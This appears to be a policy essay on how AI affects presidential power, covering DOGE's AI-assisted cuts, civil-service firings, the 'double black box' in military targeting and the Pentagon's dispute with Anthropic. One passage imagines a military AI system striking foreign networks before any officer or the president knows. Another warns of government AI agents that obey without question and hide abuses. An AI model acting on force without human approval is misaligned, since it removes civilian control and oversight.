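Artificial intelligence also makes national security decisions harder for Congress to examine. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls this problem the "double black box", which Rozenshtein (2025) explains in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. The inner box is the AI system, whose designers often cannot say why it produced a particular result. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, which keeps outsiders from examining the system. A congressional committee that gained access to the system would still have difficulty finding out why it produced its results.

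When a missile hits a school, as happened in the Iranian town of Minab at the start of the war, Congress needs the classified file on the target to learn why. If software recommended the target, Congress also needs to know which data the software used, how often it was wrong and whether the officer who approved the strike had time to check the recommendation. The military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help identify targets in Iran. Rozenshtein adds that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI program for analyzing video, can do work that once took 2,000. As with surveillance, fewer people doing the work means fewer potential witnesses.

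The inner box is not entirely new, because human analysts can't always explain their hunches either. But a committee can question an analyst under oath and compare the answers with a colleague's. Software might eventually be easier to audit than people if the law requires the military to keep complete records and let outsiders test the system. Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest uses like covert action, for which the president must sign a written approval and inform the intelligence committees.

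The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new systems before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in an agreement with the Pentagon, but a defense secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

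Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, and the act for 2026 requires notice of waivers under the directive. These laws reduce the secrecy around the weapons, at least for committee members with security clearances, but none of them gives Congress a vote on whether to use the weapons.

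They also don't settle what "hostilities" means. Under Koh's and Gaiser's reasoning, a president could send a fleet of autonomous drones to bomb a weak country for years without starting the 60-day clock, because no American would be in danger. In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy (a Democrat), Mike Lee (a Republican) and Bernie Sanders (an independent) proposed a definition that would cover any use of lethal force by American forces, including remote use. The Senate never voted on it.

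## Presidential control of a federal workforce that uses AI

A president can bomb a speedboat with the help of a few officers, but to change how the government collects taxes, pays pensions or inspects food, he needs some two million civilian employees. Most of them were hired before he took office and expect to stay after he leaves. The Constitution doesn't mention this civil service, but in practice the service has limited presidents. Since January 2025, Donald Trump has shrunk it, opened its records to his own staff and claimed the right to fire many of its members at will. Meanwhile, agencies have begun to use AI for some of its work.

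### How the civil service limits presidents

Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would sit in the Oval Office and say, "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, found the bureaucracy just as hard to govern. Hundreds of agencies make decisions separately, each holds information the others can't see, and nobody can closely supervise millions of people.

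An order usually goes from the White House to a department head, whose lawyers check what the statutes allow, and then down through bureaus and regional offices. A new regulation normally needs public notice, a period for comments and a written justification that courts will uphold. At each step somebody can object, ask for clarification, tell a reporter or be slow. Much of this is ordinary inefficiency, and it can obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose as easily as it can obstruct an abuse of power.

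Officials sometimes resist deliberately. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors in New York to drop a corruption case against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the office, resigned and wrote in a letter that the department was trading the dismissal for the mayor's help with immigration enforcement. Several more prosecutors quit before the department found lawyers willing to sign the request to dismiss. The judge granted the dismissal but made it permanent, so that the department could not pressure Adams by threatening to revive the charges. The refusals did not save the prosecution, but they gave the judge and the public a reason to examine the department's request closely.

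Congress began to protect this kind of independence after Charles Guiteau, who thought the Republican Party owed him a diplomatic post, fatally shot President James Garfield in July 1881. The Pendleton Act of January 1883 required competitive exams for about a tenth of federal jobs, let presidents extend the system to others, and prohibited firing covered employees for refusing to give a party money or work. Congress added general protection against dismissal in 1912. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency can remove most career employees only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", after notice and a chance to reply.

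Congress also kept the government's files apart. In the mid-1960s economists and officials proposed a National Data Center, which would have gathered statistical records from the census, tax and Social Security agencies on one set of computers. The center would have saved researchers much duplicated work, but files linked for research can also be used to investigate the people in them. Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey held hearings in 1966 at which witnesses warned of a computerized dossier on every American, and Congress never funded the center.

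After Watergate, Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars an agency from disclosing a person's records without consent unless an exception applies. One exception allows disclosure to the agency's own employees who need the record for their duties. Another permits a "routine use" compatible with the reason for collecting the record, once the agency has published a notice. So the Act is much weaker than a ban on combining files. A person can win damages only if the violation was intentional or willful and, since 2012, only for financial loss.

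### What the Department of Government Efficiency did

On his first day back in office, Trump renamed a White House technology office the US DOGE Service and created a temporary organization inside it. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was not legally a department, since Congress had not created it. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, led it in practice until the end of May 2025. Its small teams, including many young software engineers, went into agencies and asked for access to their payment, personnel and benefit systems.

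The best-documented case is the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. Between January 20 and March 6, 2025, it gave 20 DOGE staff access to at least 14 systems, nearly always with administrator rights, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*. Some career administrators temporarily lost their access. Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law* reports that OPM's former chief information officer testified that he granted some access in case DOGE staff needed it later, though the agency could fulfill a new request within minutes.

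In an executive order of March 20, 2025, Trump then told agency heads to remove "information silos". They had to give full access to unclassified records to officials designated by the president or the agency heads, and rescind guidance that hindered sharing between agencies. Trump also sought data from state programs that receive federal money. He had ordered much of what Congress refused to fund in the 1960s, although no single database is publicly known to hold all the data.

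The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025. Agencies fired more than 25,000 workers who were still in their probationary periods, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. About 154,000 others accepted an offer to resign and stay on the payroll for several months.

DOGE used AI mainly to speed up cuts to staff, contracts and grants. Rozenshtein says it had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, classify employees' replies to the resignation offer, and later used AI to assess whether people's weekly lists of accomplishments showed that their work was essential. Meta could not object to the use of Llama 2, because anyone can download and run it. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer wrote a program to find contracts to cancel. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the program read only the opening pages of each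 contract and valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said employees reviewed the results before canceling anything. Court filings in a lawsuit over canceled humanities grants showed that DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion.

### The lawsuits over data and firings

Unions sued to block DOGE's access to the Social Security Administration's records, which cover nearly everyone in the country. Judge Ellen Hollander blocked that access in March 2025, but the Supreme Court lifted her injunction on June 6 while the case continued. In a short order, the Court let the DOGE team see the records so that its members could do their work, but it did not explain how this complied with the Privacy Act. Three justices dissented.

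In August 2025 Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, reported that DOGE had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a cloud system that lacked independent oversight. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told the court. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, and one of them had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The department said it had found no evidence that the group received the data. The Supreme Court had acted on an incomplete record, and judges learned of the gaps from a whistleblower and the government itself.

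On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had violated the Privacy Act. She wrote that even the strictest procedures "cannot secure compliance by those willing to disregard them." Cote had issued a preliminary injunction in June 2025. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* reported that she still had to decide on a remedy. An internal OPM review had found no sign that DOGE staff exported the plaintiffs' data, and DOGE's temporary organization had expired in July.

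In the firing cases, the timing of relief mattered as much as the law. Judge William Alsup found that the government had unlawfully fired thousands of probationary workers, but he did not reinstate them. The Supreme Court had suspended his earlier reinstatement order, and by the time he ruled, many workers had found other jobs and some of their old posts no longer existed (Bednar 2026, *Slaughter's Silence*). During the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, about 4,200 employees at seven agencies received layoff notices. A judge blocked the layoffs early enough for those who had already left to return, and the administration later gave up the policy in a settlement, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*.

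### From Myers to Slaughter

The old dispute over who may fire federal officials is largely about the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president controls the whole executive branch and must be able to remove its officers. The Supreme Court has changed its position on this several times.

| Case | Official | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Myers v. United States* (1926) | Postmaster | Congress could not require the Senate's consent to a firing |
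| *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) | Federal Trade Commission member | Congress could require a cause |
| *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) | Independent counsel, who investigated senior officials | Congress could require a cause |
| *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) | Members of an accounting board | Congress could not protect both them and the commissioners who could fire them |
| *Seila Law* (2020) | Sole head of a consumer finance agency | Congress could not require a cause |
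| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | Federal Trade Commission member | Congress could not require a cause |
| *Trump v. Cook* (2026) | Federal Reserve governor | Congress could require a cause |

The 1935 case supported the independent agencies, whose heads Congress had tried to protect from removal at will. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the trade commission over policy, though the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress had first used those words for the railroad commission in 1887. The justices unanimously held that the trade commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not have to answer to the president.

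In March 2025 Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities. The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, that officials who use it are his assistants, and that he can't answer for their work unless he can remove them. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which Roberts counted as executive power. He relied on James Madison, who told the First Congress in 1789 that officers should depend on the president, and the president on the community.

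Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, should be exempt. The majority cited the Fed's resemblance to the early national banks. In the case of Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire, the Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

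Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which now look very weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had expected presidents to control them. It could take the power back, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto the bill. Congress has other tools that are easier to use. For example, the Senate can refuse to confirm new members, which can leave an agency unable to act if it falls below the minimum number of members required by statute.

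### Can the president fire everyone else?

Roberts did not say whether his reasoning covers career employees. Since 1886 the Court has let Congress restrict the firing of "inferior officers" appointed by department heads. These officers exercise significant authority under a supervisor. Bednar thinks *Slaughter* is best read as covering only agency heads. But he points out that Roberts wrote more broadly of "subordinates who exercise the President's power", and that earlier opinions had explicitly excluded the civil service from their reasoning.

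The administration has fired hundreds of career officials, citing Article II of the Constitution, which covers the presidency. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, sided with the administration against two immigration judges. The board held that "no entity, including Congress or the Board", may restrict such removals. In June the full Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the board, agreed to hear the judges' case.

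Another court reached the opposite conclusion in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026). Judge Jesse Furman held on October 26 that the firing of Maurene Comey, a prosecutor in Manhattan, violated the Civil Service Reform Act and the Constitution. She had lost her job in July 2025 despite years of outstanding reviews. Her father, James Comey, refused to certify George W. Bush's surveillance program in 2004. Furman awarded her back pay for the period before she took another job. He did not decide whether politics had motivated the firing, and the Justice Department said it would appeal, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*. In December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge go forward (Wagner (2026), *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

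Trump has also used a regulation to remove the protections. His first administration created a job category called Schedule F in 2020, and Joe Biden revoked it in 2021. OPM revived it in February 2026 as Schedule Policy/Career, which covers career jobs of a "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). On June 3 Trump moved close to 8,000 positions into it (Bogardus, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*, 2026). The Economic Policy Institute, a labor-backed research group, expects the total to reach about 50,000, or 2 percent of the workforce. Opponents are challenging the rule and the June order in court (Protect Democracy, *Amended Complaint*, 2026).

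Employees in the new category can't appeal a dismissal, and one ground for dismissing them is "subversion of presidential directives". According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*, they also can't take a whistleblower complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation across the government. Each agency handles complaints itself, so an employee who reports her agency has to rely on it for protection.

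Many federal employees already feared retaliation. In a 2025 survey that Bednar cites, 22.5 percent felt confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation, compared with 72 percent in a 2024 survey. The surveys asked somewhat different questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

Officials can sometimes refuse an order effectively without job protection. Bush could have fired James Comey at will in 2004 but gave way, because resignations at that level make news. A little-known lawyer or analyst has much less leverage, so civil service rules matter most for these employees.

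### Five ways AI could strengthen the presidency

In a lecture in October 2025, Rozenshtein argued that AI will concentrate power in the White House through five mechanisms, all possible with current technology. Four would expand what a president can do, and the fifth would tighten his control over how the government does it. Events since then support some of these mechanisms better than others.

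#### Emergency powers

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency can use special powers granted by various other statutes. The president must renew the declaration every year, but renewal is easy, and more than 40 declarations are in force. The act let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *Chadha* made that provision unenforceable. The emergency statute presidents use most is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets them block foreign transactions and regulate imports.

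Past emergencies mostly ended, but Rozenshtein expects AI to let foreign attackers probe power grids and banks continuously, so a president could always point to a threat. He imagines a cyberattack that ends in 48 hours, while the monitoring of networks and financial transactions it prompted continues. He also thinks judges defer "almost automatically" once the government cites national security and an emergency.

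His example of IEEPA now counts against that last claim. From February 2025 Trump used the Act to tax imports, first from China, Canada and Mexico and then from most of the world. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Two of Trump's appointees joined the majority. Trump attacked the justices but stopped collecting the tariffs within days. He replaced them with a 10 percent tariff under a 1974 law that limits such charges to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

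The ruling took about a year, much longer than the steel case, and by then importers had paid well over $100 billion in tariffs. The Court also did not rule on Trump's claim that trade deficits were an emergency. Tariffs are unusually easy to challenge because every importer gets a bill. Secret monitoring after a cyberattack would be much harder to contest.

#### Complete enforcement

Legislators write harsh laws knowing that prosecutors and inspectors will ignore most minor violations. If software could detect every expired visa or tax error, the president could enforce those laws far more severely than Congress intended and claim he was only doing his duty. Immigration enforcement is the closest test so far. In 2025 the immigration agency asked the tax agency for the addresses of 1.28 million people, but the tax agency supplied only about 47,000 because of poor matches. The tax agency's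 acting head resigned over the agreement to share data, and in November a judge blocked further sharing under a privacy law.

Trump has also enforced some laws less. Congress banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for a year while he arranged a sale. Selective enforcement therefore seems a more realistic danger than complete enforcement. AI would make it easy to find every violation by people the president dislikes, and he could still overlook violations by his friends.

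#### Government messaging

The First Amendment doesn't limit what the government says in its own name. Rozenshtein imagines a White House system that responds to a scandal with millions of personalized messages, telling an anxious parent that the investigation threatens police funding and telling the student next door something different. The White House's methods so far have been cruder. In January 2026, it posted a photograph of an arrested protester that had been altered with AI to make her appear to be sobbing. News organizations exposed the change the same day because the homeland security secretary had already posted the original.

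Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November 2026 despite the administration's command of social media. The losses are only weak evidence against the mechanism, because nobody has shown that the White House tried personalized persuasion on this scale.

#### Secret national security systems

The fourth mechanism, the "double black box", combines opaque software with official secrecy. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a military AI system detects an intrusion into the electrical grid at 3:47 in the morning and disables foreign military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of it at 3:51, the president at breakfast and congressional leaders from the television news. Congress is bypassed, but so is the president, who becomes responsible for an attack she never ordered. The scenario shows a loss of civilian control more than a gain in presidential power. Too little is publicly known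 about such systems to test the scenario.

#### AI that applies the president's preferences

Rozenshtein considers the fifth mechanism the most dramatic. A president has time for perhaps 30 major issues and leaves the rest to officials. A model trained on his speeches, orders and posts could predict his view on a wetlands permit or an organic food label, and agencies could use it to check every memo. It could also flag employees who seemed to disagree. The president could then control the whole executive branch in practice, at a time when the Supreme Court has made much of that control lawful.

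Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* argues that AI agents would, by default, obey the president more reliably than people do. Officials can refuse an illegal order or call a reporter, and they may worry about prosecution under a later administration. Agents that replaced them would have no such worry and no motive to refuse or leak, and the government would build them to keep its secrets.

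DOGE's projects were early steps in this direction, since they used AI to sort employees' messages and find spending the president's staff disliked. But nobody has publicly documented an agency using a model of the president's views to guide its decisions. The veterans' contracts show how unreliable a hastily built system can be. The law is also an obstacle, because statutes assign many decisions to particular officials, and courts strike down regulations that lack a reasoned explanation. An agency could hardly defend a rule by citing a software prediction that the president would like it. The law protects internal decisions, such as whom to promote, inspect or audit, much less, because judges seldom review them.

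### Does the administration obey court orders?

By mid-July 2025, courts had ruled against the administration in 165 lawsuits, according to a *Washington Post* count. In 57 of them, about a third, opponents or judges had accused it of defying or frustrating the court. These accusations do not prove defiance, and they covered delay and incomplete answers as well as open refusal. Even so, a third is a high rate of such accusations for a government that has lost in court.

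The government's worst documented record of violating court orders is in immigration cases. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to bring back planes carrying Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes continued there. He began a contempt inquiry, which appeals judges repeatedly halted. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and a George W. Bush appointee, listed 96 orders that the immigration agency had violated in 74 cases, nearly all of them that month. Many concerned people whom judges had ordered the agency to release or to give a hearing. Some of the violations happened because a surge of arrests had swamped the government's lawyers, but that doesn't excuse them.

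Compliance was much better in the tariff case. Importers had money and good lawyers, as the steel companies did in 1952, and they had a nationwide ruling that customs officers could apply at once. Detained immigrants have to enforce orders one case at a time, against an agency that can move them to another state overnight. Compliance seems to depend heavily on who won and how visible a violation would be.

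### The case for closer control

Voters choose the president but can't vote out a trade commissioner or a career lawyer. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and Roberts quoted him in *Slaughter*. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* objects that independent officials could make policy, prosecute and judge with "no meaningful check on their power", much like the railroad commissioners of 1906. Americans for Prosperity's *OPM's Final "Schedule Policy/Career" Rule is Published* defends the reclassification on similar grounds, and notes that the jobs are still career positions filled on merit.

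This argument is strongest when officials block a lawful policy because they dislike it, and weaker when they refuse to break the law, since winning an election does not entitle a president to have illegal orders obeyed. Voters also need information to hold a president accountable, and they will have less of it if employees are afraid to report violations. Nor does firing more people necessarily get more done. Bednar cites research suggesting that an agency's skills and staff help presidents achieve their goals more than tighter control does.

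Rozenshtein himself expects AI to bring faster government service and less bias. AI could also strengthen oversight. Inspectors could use it to read every contract instead of a sample. A system that handles detention cases could check each one against new court orders on the day they are issued, which might have prevented many of the violations in Minnesota. The *Lawfare* agenda includes the question of whether Congress could require government AI to answer subpoenas, report abuses to designated committees or comply automatically with injunctions. It also covers the possibility of AI that refuses illegal orders.

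Most of these ideas depend on the executive branch to install the tools and not interfere with them. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, in January 2025. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but she refused to reinstate those who sued because he could give the notice and fire them again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is better placed because it belongs to the legislative branch, so the president can't fire its head. Congress could refuse to fund an agency's AI system unless the office can inspect the system's instructions and logs, and the president could not get the funding by vetoing the bill.

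## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Federal agencies buy much of their AI from private companies, which can attach conditions to what they sell. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two conditions on the military's use of its Claude models. The Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems on national security grounds. Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about whether the administration acted lawfully.

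### The contract and its two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

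National security users had their own version of Claude, Claude Gov, with looser terms than those for ordinary customers. They could use it for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut off a model after delivering it.

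In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows surveillance that existing law "was not written to address." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

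That phrase sounds modest, but the law lets agencies buy Americans' location records without a warrant and does not ban autonomous weapons.

### The deadline of February 27

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to the military, or invoke the Defense Production Act, treating Claude as essential. The 1950 act lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for defense.

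Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 the next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he allowed agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

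About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and betrayal in a post. He ordered the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which rent computing power to Anthropic and also sell to the Pentagon, to stop doing business with either Anthropic or the Pentagon.

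The Pentagon prepared the paperwork afterward. On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum. It described Anthropic as a hostile party that might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products.

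### What is known about military use of Claude

Court records confirm that the military used Claude but give few details. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an April order from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., mentions "various military operations" since 2024 without naming any. Al Jazeera reported that the military used Claude in the January raid on Caracas, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. CNBC reported that Claude supported American operations in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The war began the day after Trump's post, so the six-month transition would have allowed this use.

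In his memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a company that supplies operational software. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought the operation was wrong. Amodei told the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop Claude's use.

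How much the department used Anthropic's models after March is less clear. In April the D.C. Circuit wrote that the department had canceled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude. But government lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts. On November 20 Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude "for sort of war activities" or for its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Mythos is especially good at finding weaknesses in software, and Michael has called it a separate national security matter.

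### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that give the government similar powers in different words.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" information technology |
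| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome so far | Lin ruled for Anthropic, August 27 | The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, 2–1, September 25 |

Congress wrote the older law because it feared that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code in military equipment. The 2018 law normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government excludes a company, but an official who finds an urgent national security interest can act first. The company then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

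Using two designations also helped the government, because a victory for Anthropic under one statute would leave the ban under the other in place. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, observes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone who relied on Claude.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin, whom Joe Biden appointed, ruled first. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated March 26, barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's boycott or the section 3252 designation. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it left the department free to switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

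On August 27 Lin made most of this permanent. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She relied largely on the officials' own statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in the posts announcing the ban, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

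The government replied that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

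Lin also found that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, as the Fifth Amendment requires when there is no emergency. A response would have mattered because Michael's main fear was mistaken. The Pentagon tests each Claude model before deploying it, and Anthropic can't access the model afterward. By the summer, the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might secretly sabotage a future version.

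On the statute, Lin reasoned that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. She also found procedural failures. The law requires the secretary to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but his letters to six committees discussed none. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post and was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The government conceded that no statute authorized the boycott of Anthropic by military contractors.

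#### The claim about separation of powers

Anthropic lost the argument closest to the steel seizure case of 1952. It claimed that neither the Constitution nor any statute let Trump order every agency to stop using a company's products. Lin replied that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, a rule from the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Dalton v. Specter*. Anthropic had cited four contracting laws and Congress's control of spending only in passing, and she held that this did not show Trump clearly lacked any constitutional power to give the order.

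Harry Truman seized private property, while Trump told agencies what to stop buying. Supervising purchases is ordinary executive work, so it is harder to show that a president lacks authority over it. But Congress has regulated federal contracting in detail, and a company that based its case on those laws might do better.

Lin still blocked Trump's directive because she found it retaliatory. Her ruling is a narrow check, because the First Amendment claim would have been much weaker if Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude without attacking Anthropic's opinions.

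### The D.C. Circuit's refusal and its September decision

Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. On April 8, three judges refused. They acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. They also noted that Amodei had called some Pentagon statements lies, which made continued dealings harder. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly.

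At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, stressed that AI is unpredictable. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin later found the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

The court ruled for the government on September 25. The decision depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate." Katsas, joined by Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. He rejected the argument that the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited the law to bad motives. On his reading, the law applies to what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. National Law Review reports that he thought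 Lin had reasonably found no bad motive but considered this irrelevant under the broader statute.

Katsas also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. He doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic's reputation more than an ordinary termination would have, since the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion. He found that the need to act quickly justified giving Anthropic a hearing only after the designation.

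Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She applied the common rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. Under that rule, "otherwise manipulate" would cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage and malicious functions in the same list. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

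Her concern seems justified. National Law Review gives the example of an application developer, which could "manipulate" its application by pushing out an update. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading the secretary could designate almost any of them. He must still find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are unavailable, but the court accepted those findings here without requiring a detailed comparison of alternatives.

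The two courts disagreed more directly about free speech. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over the contract dispute, because officials had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published his criticisms. Lin treated the continued negotiations as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was dangerous. Each ruling seems strongest on the act it reviewed. A dispute over contract terms explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude in its own systems, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop too or why a contractor could not sell Anthropic something unrelated to defense.

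### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

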